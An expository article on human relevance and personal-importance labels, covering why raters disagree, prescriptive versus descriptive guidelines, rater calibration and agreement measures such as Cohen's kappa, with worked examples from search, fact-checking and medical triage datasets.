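# Relevance and importance labels from human raters: disagreement, personal differences and what they do to training and test data

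## What relevance labels are and why people give different ones

A relevance label records one person's judgement of how well an item serves a stated need or question. The item may be an email, a search result, a paragraph or a factual claim, and the label may be a yes or no, a grade on a scale or a choice from a list. Developers of search engines, email filters and AI assistants collect many such labels because they need examples of what people find useful to build systems that can identify it. People who label the same item often disagree. One of them may have misread it, or it may matter to one and not to the other, and developers can't tell which from the labels alone.

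### How a label is made

A rater (also called an annotator, assessor or judge) reads an item and picks a label for it by following a guideline, the written instructions that explain what each label means and how to choose. Suppose a software company wants to find the fault reports in its support mail. It has to decide whether an item is a single message or a whole thread, write down what counts as a fault report, find raters and collect their answers. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, treat this work as measurement in the social scientist's sense, in which a team defines a concept, turns the definition into an instrument, applies it to each item and checks the results. Here the concept is a fault report, and the instrument is the guideline together with the form that raters fill in.

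Small choices early in a labelling project affect the resulting labels. One of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed had worked on labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The interviewee's team chose longer passages as the items to label because it expected raters to agree more on them. A remark made three times in one exchange therefore counted once, although the interviewee conceded that repetition increases a remark's effect on listeners.

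Developers use the finished labels to train and test models. A model learns from the labeled items in a training set to predict labels for new items. Developers then compare its predictions with the labels in a test set, which the model does not see during training. Both uses normally assume a gold label, a single label per item that is treated as correct. A bad gold label in the training set teaches the model the wrong thing, and one in the test set causes a good answer to be counted as an error. Bad gold labels are also hard to notice. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, reported that in standard practice a single rater saw the vast majority of items, often more than 90 percent, and that the raters shared only a small portion for measuring agreement. A data set may therefore appear free of disagreement only because most of its items had one rater.

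### Relevant to what, important to whom

Saracevic (2007), in Part II of the literature review *Relevance*, points out that relevance is always relevance to something, even when no one states what. A document or message is relevant to a query, task or problem with respect to some property, such as its topic or usefulness, and often to a degree that people can rate on a scale. The right label for the same document can therefore change if the task or property changes.

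Information scientists have names for several of these relations. Topical relevance is only about whether the document covers the subject of the query. Pertinence is how well it fits with what the person already knows. Situational relevance, or utility, is how useful it is for the task at hand. Saracevic adds affective relevance, which is how the document relates to a person's goals, emotions and motivations. The review also describes a scheme by the information scientist Dagobert Soergel in which the main kinds are nested. A document is topically relevant if it can help to answer the question, pertinent if the person can also understand and use it, and has utility if it also gives that person something new. For example, a doctor and a patient might type the same question about a drug and get the same clinical trial report. The report is on topic for both of them, but perhaps only the doctor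 can understand it. If the doctor has already read it, it has no utility for either of them, because it gives the doctor nothing new.

An outsider becomes less able to judge relevance with each of those steps. A third-party rater, someone who labels items on behalf of somebody else, can check whether the report is about the drug but cannot know what the doctor read last month. Don Swanson wrote in 1986 that for relevance in this subjective sense "the requester is the final arbiter". He contrasted it with objective relevance, which rests on a logical relation between request and document.

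Personal importance, at the far end of this range, is how much an item matters to one person at a particular time. A question about it must therefore specify the person, the purpose and the time. Most careful readers could settle whether a message is relevant to the query "office lease", but its importance depends on who receives it and when. A letter from the landlord is important this week to the colleague who must decide whether to sign. Next year it will interest that colleague only as a record, and it may never concern the person who runs payroll. Stating a question narrows the gap between relevance and personal importance but does not close it, because even people who enter the same search query want different things from the results.

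There is some evidence that relevance labels depend on when people give them. In Part III of the review, Saracevic (2007) describes a study that followed 11 students through a term of preparing research proposals. They judged 23 percent of references relevant in the initial phase, 11 percent in the middle and 13 percent in the final one, but their criteria hardly changed. Across many such studies, Saracevic finds that people use much the same criteria but weight them differently. For example, children care little about the authority of a source, while university teachers care a great deal. The studies were small and their methods varied widely, and Saracevic offers these generalisations as hypotheses. If they hold, two people can agree on what relevance is and still label the same document differently.

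Laboratory tests of search systems have mostly set all this aside. According to Saracevic, they assume that relevance depends only on topic, is either yes or no, does not depend on which other documents a rater has seen, stays fixed over time and is consistent between raters. The studies in the review contradicted every one of these assumptions. Search still improved enormously under them, which is a good reason to consider them useful simplifications for some purposes. They are much less useful for personal importance, because they leave out most of what one wants to know about it.

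### Three sources of disagreement

Raters may disagree because the item or the guideline is unclear. Suppose a message reads only "Can we move it to Thursday?" and nothing shows what "it" is. One rater might assume the sender means a client meeting and mark the message important, while another might assume lunch and not mark it important.

A rater may also make a mistake. For example, she may skim a message, miss the line asking for a signature by five o'clock, and label the message unimportant, though she would correct the label if she read the message again.

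People may also give different labels because different things matter to them. A notice that the car park will close on Monday matters to a colleague who drives to work but not to one who cycles. Both have read it correctly, and if they were asked what is important to them, both of their labels are right.

Harvey and colleagues draw a finer distinction between ambiguity, where the instructions leave the label open, and impossibility, where the item does not hold enough information for anyone to label it. A better guideline can resolve ambiguity. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". Raters may label Berlin a place or an organisation until someone tells them how to treat a city name that stands for a government. But a better guideline will not reveal what "it" was in the message about Thursday.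 Harvey and colleagues also list the rater's identity as a source of trouble separate from error and subjectivity. For example, if a project sets out to record what people prefer, a label from an AI system is the wrong kind of label even when it matches what a person would have chosen.

Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers of labelling projects confused these causes. The managers treated every label with low agreement as an error, rejected the work of many raters and declined to pay them. Widespread disagreement more likely comes from a fault in the instructions or the items, which dismissing the raters doesn't fix.

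In practice, the causes of disagreement mix. Xu and Jurgens (2026) note in *Beyond Consensus* that an unclear text can lead people of different backgrounds to systematically different readings. They also cite a finding that raters gave inconsistent responses around 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. Some of the apparent disagreement between two raters would therefore also appear if one rater labelled the same items again a few weeks later. Not all of this inconsistency is carelessness, because even a conscientious rater can waver over an unclear item. Statistical methods can partly separate the causes, given the right data.

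Judgements of importance also affect tasks that are not about importance. *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (2026) presents two collections of texts in which several raters marked features such as which expressions refer to the same thing and how statements connect. The paper lists raters' differing sense of which passages matter most as one of the factors behind their disagreements.

### Agreement is not enough

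Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree. Validity is how well a label or score measures what people take it to measure.

Labels can be reliable without being valid. If raters followed a guideline to mark every message containing the word "urgent" as important, any two raters would produce nearly identical labels, and so would one rater on two different days. But the labels would be a poor measure of importance, because an advertisement headed "Urgent: last chance to save" would count as important and a note from the company's lawyer that didn't use the word would not. The same labels would be an excellent record of where the word "urgent" occurs, so their validity depends on the claim they are used to support.

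Aroyo and Welty describe a case from an early-2000s project on extracting relations between people, places and organisations from text. Under the project's guideline, raters had to assume that geographic relations do not change. A sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming "here" to escape the chaos in the nation's capital therefore counted as placing her in the capital, although on one clear reading she has left it. Aroyo and Welty conclude that more precise rules remove disagreement but don't improve the labels, because raters end up making choices they may not believe.

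Most of the labelling project managers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed calculated agreement between raters and tried to get it high, though several acknowledged that high agreement need not mean correct labels. They felt that outsiders would not accept the data without high agreement.

Reliability also has two forms: agreement between raters, and whether the same rater gives the same label again. Researchers rarely check the second. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found it reported in 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language processing. For personal importance, this second check is more informative. If the driver and the cyclist would each repeat their own label for the car-park notice next week, their labels are reliable, even if they disagree with each other.

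### One hundred messages

Suppose two colleagues, A and B, read the same 100 work messages, and each marks every message as important or not important to them personally.

| | B marks it important | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A marks it important** | 10 | 10 |
| **A does not** | 10 | 70 |

Different causes of disagreement could produce this table. A may negotiate with suppliers while B looks after the servers, so that each has ten messages that concern nobody else. If nobody defined "important", A may have taken it to mean "needs a reply" and B "worth keeping". Or one of them may have been tired. An agreement coefficient such as kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance, is calculated from the table alone, so it is the same in all three cases.

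The ten messages that both marked are also open to doubt, because A and B may have chosen them for different reasons or been misled by the same alarming subject line. The table's usefulness also depends on the claim it is meant to support. A's marks are a natural source for a filter that serves A. For a filter that serves the whole office, someone must first decide how to treat a message that matters to only one member, and that decision can't be made from the counts.

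### Noise or information

Whether raters agree can depend on the question they are asked, even when the items are the same. *Data annotations as pedagogical hints* (Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four pictures of animals. Raters typically agree on whether each picture shows a cat or a dog, but they differ on whether the animal is calm, neutral or playful. In the older machine learning view, every item has one correct label and disagreement is noise, so the remedies are to train the raters, tighten the guideline and use the majority's label. That approach is sensible for many questions, but not for ones like the animal's mood.

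Saracevic describes a test from the 1950s in which two organisations compared their rival ways of indexing documents. Each searched the same 15,000 documents for 98 requests and judged for itself which results were relevant. Their judgements differed so much that the two groups met to reconcile them. Even after that meeting, their rate of agreement was only 30.9 percent, and the evaluation collapsed. According to Saracevic, later evaluators concluded that they should never use more than one judge per query, which avoids such disputes but leaves any disagreement between judges unrecorded.

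Aroyo and Welty argued for keeping the disagreement between raters. They asked groups of people which medical relation a sentence expresses between two terms in it. Everyone agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expresses the relation "treats". Raters split over another sentence, which reported that people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War. The split is informative because the sentence hints at a relation between antibiotics and typhus without stating one. Disagreement could also expose a fault in the task. In one experiment the most popular choice overall was "other", a sign that the list of relations did not suit the sentences. This evidence supports the claim that the spread of labels can reveal unclear items and badly chosen categories, which is narrower than Aroyo and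 Welty's claim that, outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative. They still mark raters as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and generally agree with nobody else in it.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation", which many researchers now use for disagreement in which more than one label is defensible. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold, and she does not count errors, such as slips of attention, as variation. She accepts that there is a single truth for questions on which people highly agree, such as whether a picture contains a bird. She objects to assuming a single truth where several answers are plausible, and to building that assumption into the data, the model and the test.

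Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) go further. After reviewing research from 2020 to 2025 at seven conferences, they call the single-truth approach a "positivistic fallacy" that treats disagreement, a vital signal, as technical noise. Taken literally, that leaves little room for mistakes, such as when a rater skipped the line about the signature. Khurana and colleagues separate ambiguous items, which lack information that a reader would need, from "polyphonic" ones, which are open to several valid views even when their meaning is plain. One more line of context might settle the ambiguous message about Thursday, but no amount of context will make the driver and the cyclist care equally about the car-park notice, which is polyphonic.

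*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things a label could be meant to match. Each item may have one true label, which all raters try to reach, or a true label for each rater. Raters can make mistakes in either case, because a person can fail to express their own view. For the 100 messages, a true label for each rater is the natural choice, since the question was what matters to each colleague, though A may still have overlooked a message that matters to A.

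## Writing the guideline and calibrating the raters

An office manager's guideline to "mark important messages" leaves open who a message must be important to, whether everyone should apply the same standard, and what to do with a message that matters a little. Each colleague will answer these questions in their own way, and nobody will be able to reconstruct their answers from the labels. Writing a guideline mostly means settling such questions in advance, and every choice involves a trade-off.

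### Whose view the rater takes

The simplest instruction is to answer for oneself. This has a large advantage for labels of personal importance, because the rater already knows what she is working on and what she read yesterday. The instruction still needs to be explicit, or raters may guess what other people would think. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) asked one group of raters for their personal opinion of social media posts and told them to disregard how they thought others would see the posts. However, such labels describe only the people who gave them. A team that wants to know about customers in general has to recruit raters as a pollster would, and Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative spread of opinion on each item takes dozens of raters, if not hundreds. They mention a data set with 641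 raters that covers 15 texts.

A guideline can instead describe a user for whom the rater answers, such as a payroll clerk in the last week of the month. Raters who don't know the user can then do the work, and they all start from the same facts. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to patients' messages to their doctors. Nurses and physicians judged which of two patients needed care sooner. They saw each patient's diagnoses and medications beside the message, and they often used this record to decide between cases of similar urgency. But a description only helps with what its author thought to include. A medical record lists facts that clinicians have found to matter, and nobody keeps a comparable record for payroll clerks.

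Google's raters must represent people in their assigned language and location, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026), which reports that Google counted about 16,000 of these contractors in 2023. Google used to head this instruction "Raters Must Represent the User", but its *General Guidelines* (2019) replaced "the User" with "People in their Rating Locale". Search Engine Land's *Google search quality guidelines update emphasizes users of diverse backgrounds* says the revision stressed diversity and impartiality. Rating for a typical reader suits a product that shows everyone much the same results. But the rater has to guess what people she has never met would think, and she may just give her own opinion. A personal inbox has only one reader, so rating for a typical reader is not much use there.

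### One standard or many opinions

Röttger and colleagues argue that a guideline writer must also decide whether to discourage differences of opinion or collect them. In what they call the prescriptive paradigm, the writer sets out one belief about what the labels mean, and raters apply it even if they disagree. A social media company needs labels of this kind to enforce a content policy. In the descriptive paradigm, raters give their own beliefs and the data set works like a very detailed survey, which is what a researcher needs to study what different people find hateful.

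To show how much the guideline matters, researchers gave three groups of 20 raters the same 200 Twitter posts. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, measures agreement among a group of raters. It is 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

| Group | What the raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
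| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The prescriptive question, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group had an official-sounding question and a one-sentence definition, but its raters agreed no better than the people who gave their personal feelings. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. The brief definition apparently left raters applying their own views while believing that they were applying criteria. The researchers picked only posts that had split an earlier set of raters two to one, and the kappas would probably be higher on ordinary posts, so the gap between the groups matters more than the kappas themselves.

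Under a prescriptive guideline, a disagreement calls for action because either a rater has misapplied the guideline or the guideline has a gap. Outsiders can also read the guideline and object to it. But no author can foresee every case, raters need time to learn a long document (the one for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 was 300 pages long), and the author has to choose one belief over the others. A descriptive guideline is short and preserves minority views, but it leaves the team with no right answer to check a rater against, so the team can't tell a mistake from an opinion. An agreement coefficient then measures at best how subjective the task is, and is weak evidence of how well the raters did it.

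Röttger and colleagues mainly criticize data sets that fall between the prescriptive and descriptive approaches. One project they reviewed gave raters 11 fine-grained criteria for hate speech, including whether a post uses a "problematic" hashtag. Raters can apply that criterion only by consulting their own opinions, so the labels neither follow one standard nor record opinions in a form anyone could interpret. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) similarly advises choosing an approach based on the intended use. It recommends a prescriptive guideline for a content moderation system and suggests a looser definition with fewer criteria for a descriptive version of the same task.

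### Grades, comparisons and separate criteria

A grade gives each item a value that means something on its own, so a developer can pick a cut-off and build a filter. Google's raters grade how well a result serves the searcher in five steps, from "Fails to Meet" to "Fully Meets". But people use scales differently. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had three raters score 1,000 texts from 0 for fully objective to 100 for fully subjective. They chose a fine scale to allow for subtle differences. One rater gave 391 texts a 0 and 234 texts a 100, in effect making a yes-or-no judgment on most of the collection.

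Comparing two items avoids this problem, because the rater only has to decide which comes first. Gatto and colleagues argue for comparisons in medicine because clinicians' ideas of "urgent" vary with their specialty, experience and location, and because a category such as "urgent" leaves the messages inside it unordered. They wrote two sets of 30 patient messages and had clinicians compare every pair within each set, with no ties allowed. Two of the clinicians labelled the same 20 pairs and agreed on 17. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement coefficient, was 0.63. The researchers say they kept this check small because of cost. The number of pairs among *n* items is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so 30 messages make 435 pairs and 100 make 4,950.

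Comparisons also have no zero point, so some message ranks first even on a quiet day, and a developer can't tell from the ranking whether it is worth interrupting anyone for. Using both formats is therefore common. Gatto and colleagues derived most of their pairs from a graded scale, and Google, according to Rijo, ran 124,942 experiments in 2023 in which raters compared two sets of results side by side.

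A third format breaks the judgement into several yes-or-no questions. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) uses this format to label the reasons to buy that sentences in commercial documents give a customer. Experts sorted the reasons into three kinds (performance; user experience and brand; obligation and safety) and wrote three questions for each. To test the wording, the researchers had five language models answer all nine questions for 4,699 sentences. When at least one model found a "mandatory requirement", all five agreed in 20.1 percent of cases and split three to two in 38.2 percent. When at least one found "perceived quality", all five agreed in 44.9 percent. Among the sentences that gave any reason, 44.6 percent gave reasons of more than one kind.

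These results call for different repairs. "Mandatory" needs a better definition, because a requirement can come from a law, a contract or the way a machine works. A better definition won't help a rater who must pick one category for a sentence that clearly promises both speed and pleasant use. For such sentences, the guideline should either allow two labels or include a rule for breaking ties. This fault in the scheme affected people as well as the models. When five human experts later gave several hundred of the sentences one category each, they also had most trouble at the boundary between performance and user experience. They split over 37.5 percent of the sentences there, against about 15 percent at the other boundaries.

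Separate questions take longer to answer, which is why Rair and colleagues didn't ask their experts the nine questions. Someone must also decide how to combine the answers. For messages, one might ask whether there is a deadline, whether money is at stake and whether the recipient personally has to reply. The answers for a farewell note from a close colleague would all be no, yet the recipient might care about it more than anything else that arrived that day.

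Whatever format the guideline takes, it helps to know which part a rater relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters normally don't record this, so no one can later tell which rule led to which label. It proposes recording the relevant guidelines next to each label. A team could then trace a disagreement to a particular rule.

### Giving a vague word a usable meaning

Search researchers have long dealt with the vagueness of "relevant" by giving raters more than the query. TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US standards agency, supplies a written description of what the person needs. The query "office lease" might come with a note that the person wants to know how a tenant can end a lease early, and that advertisements for offices do not count. *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of accepted answers instead, and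 a passage is relevant if it supports at least one of them. This rule excludes passages that help in other ways, such as by showing that the question is based on a mistake. On 700 query-passage pairs, the majority vote of three crowd workers matched expert labels 93.8 percent of the time, averaged over relevant and irrelevant passages.

"Urgent" is easier to rate if the scale refers to time. Gatto and colleagues developed six levels with a team of clinicians. At level 1 the patient needs emergency care, at level 2 same-day care and at level 3 a visit within one to three days. Level 4 is a visit that can wait, level 5 is self-treatment with remote advice, and level 6 requires no action. Two clinicians who disagree about the word "urgent" may still agree that a patient with back pain after a fall should come in tomorrow. An office version could ask whether the recipient would want to see a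 message within the hour, today, this week or never. Such a scale measures urgency, which is only part of importance, so a job offer that is open for a month would score low.

Fact-checkers have a similar problem defining "worth checking". For ClaimBuster, an early system for finding claims in political debates, raters judged whether the general public would care if a sentence was true. In *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018), a collaboration between the British charity Full Fact and two universities, Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues dropped that question because they considered importance subjective and always changing. Claims about the EU, for instance, became much more important in Britain after the 2016 referendum.

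Full Fact already had a definition of a claim, "an assertion about the world that can be checked", but it proved insufficient as examples accumulated. The team then tried a simple choice between claim and non-claim, with a list of qualities such as "trivial" and "explicit". This let raters' political views influence the labels again, because one rater might find "The NHS is there for everyone" trivial while another read it as a statement of law. Under the final guideline, raters assign each sentence to one of seven categories: a quantity, a correlation or cause, a law or rule, a prediction, a personal experience, some other claim, or no claim at all.

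Eighty volunteers sorted 6,304 sentences from political television programmes into these categories, with an alpha of 0.46. The researchers then compared two ways of merging the seven categories into "claim" and "not a claim". When only quantities counted as claims, and predictions and personal experiences were left out of the data, alpha rose to 0.70. When causes, laws and predictions also counted, it was 0.53. They chose the second version despite its lower agreement because fact-checkers did not want to miss claims. More projects should consider accepting lower agreement to get labels closer to what their users need.

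The labels still partly reflect importance. The chosen version treats the "other" category, which includes statements about how a politician voted, as "not a claim", partly because raters often confused the two and partly because Full Fact seldom writes about such statements. The second reason is an editorial preference, which the labels were supposed to exclude. In four live sessions, fact-checkers using the finished tool also kept highlighting the claims that interested them. The tool had found all of these, along with others they passed over. The new categories cover the part of "worth checking" that outside raters can judge and leave the rest to the fact-checkers.

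Google's written instructions for raters are about as detailed as anyone's. The current edition, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), is 182 pages long. Raters give each result two ratings. Page Quality measures whether the page achieves its purpose and deserves trust, and Needs Met measures whether it serves this particular searcher. An excellent page can therefore get a low Needs Met rating if it doesn't answer the searcher's question. Raters also consider the type of query, such as whether the searcher wants to learn something, reach a certain website or visit a place nearby.

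Rating guidelines keep changing. Google's *search quality rater guidelines update* (2023) announced simpler definitions for the Needs Met scale. The January 2025 edition added advice on less likely interpretations of a query, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025). The September 2025 edition added examples for AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in Google's search results, and Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* quotes Google as calling it a minor update. Even small changes can shift where raters draw the line between two grades, so a team that wants to compare labels from different editions should have raters relabel some of the old items under the new text.

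### Importance to a question

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, kept the word "importance" and defined it so that people outside the project could apply it. Their benchmark consists of 1,913 claims from AI-written answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. A claim is "main" if it could stand alone as a full or partial answer to the question, "sub" if it gives related information without answering, and "irrelevant" if it does neither. For the question of whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, the claim that a call is generally free is main, the claim that the hospital may charge for treatment is sub, and the claim that Japanese fire engines are red is irrelevant. Wrong answers and "I do not know" also count as main, so raters can judge importance without knowing the correct answer.

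Three professional raters labelled every claim, and majority voting settled the importance of 97 percent of them. Two more people then relabelled 50 claims, and both agreed with the benchmark's label on 48 of them (96 percent). About 65 percent of the claims are "sub", but three people picking labels at random in the benchmark's proportions would all match only about 30 percent of the time, so how common that label is doesn't explain the agreement. With only 50 claims relabelled, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 87 to 99 percent. The distinction was also useful, because all six language models tested were worse at checking main claims than sub claims, by 4 to 12 percentage points, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of them.

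This definition would not carry over to personal importance as it stands, because it relies on a question printed on the rater's screen, and an inbox has no such question. Someone who called an ambulance last night may care most about the hospital's bill, which the benchmark labels as supplementary. Users could write down the missing questions. The payroll clerk might note on Monday that she needs to know whose bank details have changed, and strangers could then label each message as main, sub or irrelevant to that. They would probably agree quite well, but they would be measuring relevance only to the questions she wrote down, so they would label a message about a fire in the building as irrelevant.

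### Calibrating the raters

A pilot round can reveal problems in a draft guideline that are hard to foresee. Several raters label the same small batch without conferring, and the team looks at what went wrong. In a pilot on 219 AI-written answers, Niwa and colleagues found that raters needed sources missing from the list of permitted websites, and added two groups of sites to it.

The raters then discuss the items they labeled differently. If one of them skipped a line, the guideline can stay as it is. If two of them understood a rule differently, its author should rewrite it. If they understood it the same way and still disagree, a prescriptive project should decide which label to use, while a descriptive project should keep both. After a revision, the raters label again. The new batch should include items nobody has discussed, because agreement on the discussed items may only show that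 the raters remember what the team decided.

Practice items with known answers are used to train raters and later to test them. Google's contractors have to pass a test on the guidelines before they start. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues describe a master's thesis by Vigdis Hanto and Mats Tostrup on which claims are worth checking. Hanto and Tostrup used 35 control claims to measure raters' skill, and kept 264 of 2,100 labelled sentences as high quality. Filtering this heavily may remove a lot of careless work, but it can also remove people who read a poor guideline differently from its author. Harvey and colleagues give an example of managers who rejected raters when the instructions were at fault.

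Raters' standards also drift. One of the Estonian raters noticed that after several subjective texts in a row she began to look for signs of objectivity, and probably scored the next texts lower than she otherwise would have. Showing each rater the items in a different random order keeps such effects from building up on the same items, but doesn't remove them. To measure them, a team has to repeat some items, as Rair and colleagues did when they put 111 repeats into the 500 sentences they gave their experts. Asking raters how certain they feel can't replace repeats, because in the Estonian data certainty had almost no relation to how far raters disagreed. Repeats for personal importance need a short interval or a stated date, because the landlord's letter really is less important next year and a changed label for it wouldn't be a sign of drift.

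### What changed in the Estonian ratings

A second round of labelling appears at first to have worked very well for the Estonian data set. Gailit and colleagues selected 250 of their 1,000 texts, including all 220 on which one rater's score differed by more than 50 points from the average of the other two. They invited the same three raters to score these texts again four months later, and two did. The table shows Pearson correlations, which are near 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together and near 0 when they are unrelated.

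| Scores compared | Texts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The two returning raters, first round | All 1,000 | 0.627 |
| Any two of the three raters, first round | The selected 250 | Below 0.24 |
| The two returning raters, second round | The selected 250 | 0.678 |
| Each returning rater with her own first scores | The selected 250 | 0.579 and 0.419 |

(The article is inconsistent about whether some of the first-round figures for the selected texts are negative, but on either reading none is above 0.24.)

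Gailit and colleagues report no improvement to the guideline and no discussion among the raters that could explain the change. The raters were told only that the aim was to see how scores might differ after four months, not that most of the texts were contentious. They recognised a few texts but did not remember the scores they had given.

Most of the improvement probably comes from how the researchers chose the texts. Suppose a school picks the exam papers on which two examiners differed most and has both mark them again. Some of the gaps came from a lapse of attention or a passing mood, and few of those will recur on the same papers, so the marks will be closer the second time even if nobody has spoken to the examiners. This is called regression to the mean. In the Estonian case, it brought the pair back to roughly the level of agreement they first had on the whole collection. It also fits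 the last row of the table, where each rater's new scores were closer to her colleague's new scores than to her own old ones. We would expect this if the old scores for these texts contained many one-off errors.

Two other things had changed. The rater who often used the ends of the scale did not return, although her absence can't explain why the other two agreed better with each other. Both of them had scored 1,000 texts by then, so practice may have helped. Neither change involved the instructions, but if the researchers had rewritten the guideline between the rounds, the same jump in agreement would have looked like proof that the new wording worked. To test whether calibration works, a team should relabel a random sample of items, and ideally have a second group relabel them under the old guideline.

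### Agreeing with the author

Raters who practise on the guideline author's examples, hear the author's rulings and keep their place by matching the author's answers may agree more only because they have learned what the author likes. According to Konstantinovskiy and colleagues, ClaimBuster's developers kept the labels that agreed with their own to ensure good agreement and a shared understanding of the task. This more or less guaranteed high agreement, so the agreement was no evidence about what the general public wants to know.

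Selecting raters can have the same effect unintentionally. In Hanto and Tostrup's study, raters with a background in the natural sciences agreed with each other more about which claims were worth checking than those from the humanities and medicine did. Raters in their forties also scored higher on the control claims than younger ones. There were few control claims, so these patterns may not hold elsewhere. Still, if a project had kept only its most consistent raters, it would have ended up with older scientists, and its labels would have reflected scientists' views on what deserves checking.

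I think the objection accurately describes prescriptive labelling, but whether it is a criticism depends on what the labels are for. Raters who enforce a company's content policy are supposed to apply someone else's view, and anyone can read and dispute the policy. The same labels are a problem when they are used as evidence of what people in general find important. A practice item has a known answer only because someone decided it, so a descriptive project should restrict practice items to matters of fact, such as whether the message asks for a signature.

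A team can also test whether a guideline reflects its author's taste. It could have two people write guidelines for the same concept without consulting each other, train a separate group of raters on each, and compare the groups' labels. If agreement is high within the groups and low between them, the raters have learned their authors' preferences. For personal importance, the team can test more directly by showing the labels to the people who received the messages and asking whether the labels are right.

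### Two guidelines for important messages

The office manager's instruction to "mark important messages" can now become two different guidelines. The prescriptive one states a rule for the company:

> Mark this message important if someone at the company must act within one working day to avoid (1) missing a legal or contractual deadline or (2) leaving a customer without service. Judge by the content, even if the subject line says "urgent". Ignore whether the message matters to you. Write down the number of the criterion you used. If the message does not contain enough information, choose "cannot tell".

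The descriptive one collects each recipient's view:

> You received this message at work. Thinking only of your own work today, how soon would you want to see it: within the hour, today, this week, later or never? There is no correct answer and we expect colleagues to differ, so ignore what they or your manager would choose. If you cannot tell what the message is about, choose "cannot tell".

The prescriptive version would still need worked examples and a pilot, because the short definition did little for Röttger and colleagues' control group. Once raters apply it consistently, strangers could produce the labels, and the company could use them to train and test a filter for a shared inbox. But the labels would not show what employees care about. For example, the notice about the car park meets neither criterion, so it would count as unimportant even for the colleague who drives.

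The descriptive labels could train a filter for each person who supplied enough of them, and they would show how much colleagues' priorities differ. Only the recipients can provide these labels, and the labels apply to the day they were given. Because there is no single correct label for a message, a developer could not use them alone to judge whether a filter for the whole office is right.

The choice of guideline also affects how to interpret the 20 messages on which colleagues A and B disagreed. Under the prescriptive guideline, each disagreement is a problem to look into, because at least one colleague misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear. Under the descriptive guideline, both colleagues' labels may be accurate for all 20 messages, and the team would need to ask A and B again to find any mistakes.

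## Measuring how far raters agree

Colleagues A and B agreed on 80 of their 100 messages. Whether that is a lot depends on how often they would have agreed by chance, and on whether agreeing that a message is unimportant counts as much as agreeing that one is important. Agreement coefficients differ on both points, and the same labels can show high agreement on one coefficient and low agreement on another.

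### Raw agreement and overlap

Raw agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way. Of 100 messages, raters A and B both marked 10 and both left 70 unmarked, so their raw agreement is (10 + 70)/100 = 0.80.

Most of that figure comes from messages that neither rater marked. Someone building a filter for important messages may care more about the 30 messages that at least one of them marked. Both marked 10 of those 30, an overlap (Jaccard coefficient) of 0.33. A related measure, positive agreement, divides the 10 shared marks by the average number of marks per rater, which gives 10/20 = 0.50. In this example, it also means that B marked half of the messages A marked.

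Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, show that raw agreement is a weighted average of agreement on positive labels and agreement on negative ones. For A and B, these are 0.50 and 0.875, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 because a fifth of their labels are "important". Agreement on positive labels therefore has less effect on raw agreement when positive labels are rarer.

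Another advantage of overlap is that it doesn't require a count of the unmarked items. *Social tagging in the life sciences* uses positive agreement to compare the tags that different people gave to the same document, because there is no definite number of tags they could have used but didn't. The same problem would arise if A and B each searched an old archive for important messages. But overlap doesn't correct for chance agreement. Two people who each marked 90 of 100 messages at random would have an overlap of about 0.82.

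### Cohen's kappa

Suppose A and B had each marked 20 messages without reading any. The chance that both mark a given message is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the chance that both leave it unmarked is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They would therefore agree on about 68 messages by luck alone. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares the agreement they reached beyond that with the most they could have reached:

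κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

As with Fleiss' kappa, 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Kappa also equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement, and Vanbelle and colleagues find it more intuitive to think in terms of disagreement. For A and B, kappa is 1 − 0.20/0.32, so they disagreed 0.625 times as often as they would have by marking at random.

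To calculate the agreement expected if raters marked messages at random, Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own rate of marking, while Scott's pi, an older coefficient, uses the average of the two rates. The two coefficients are equal for A and B, who each marked 20 messages, but differ when one rater marks more messages than the other.

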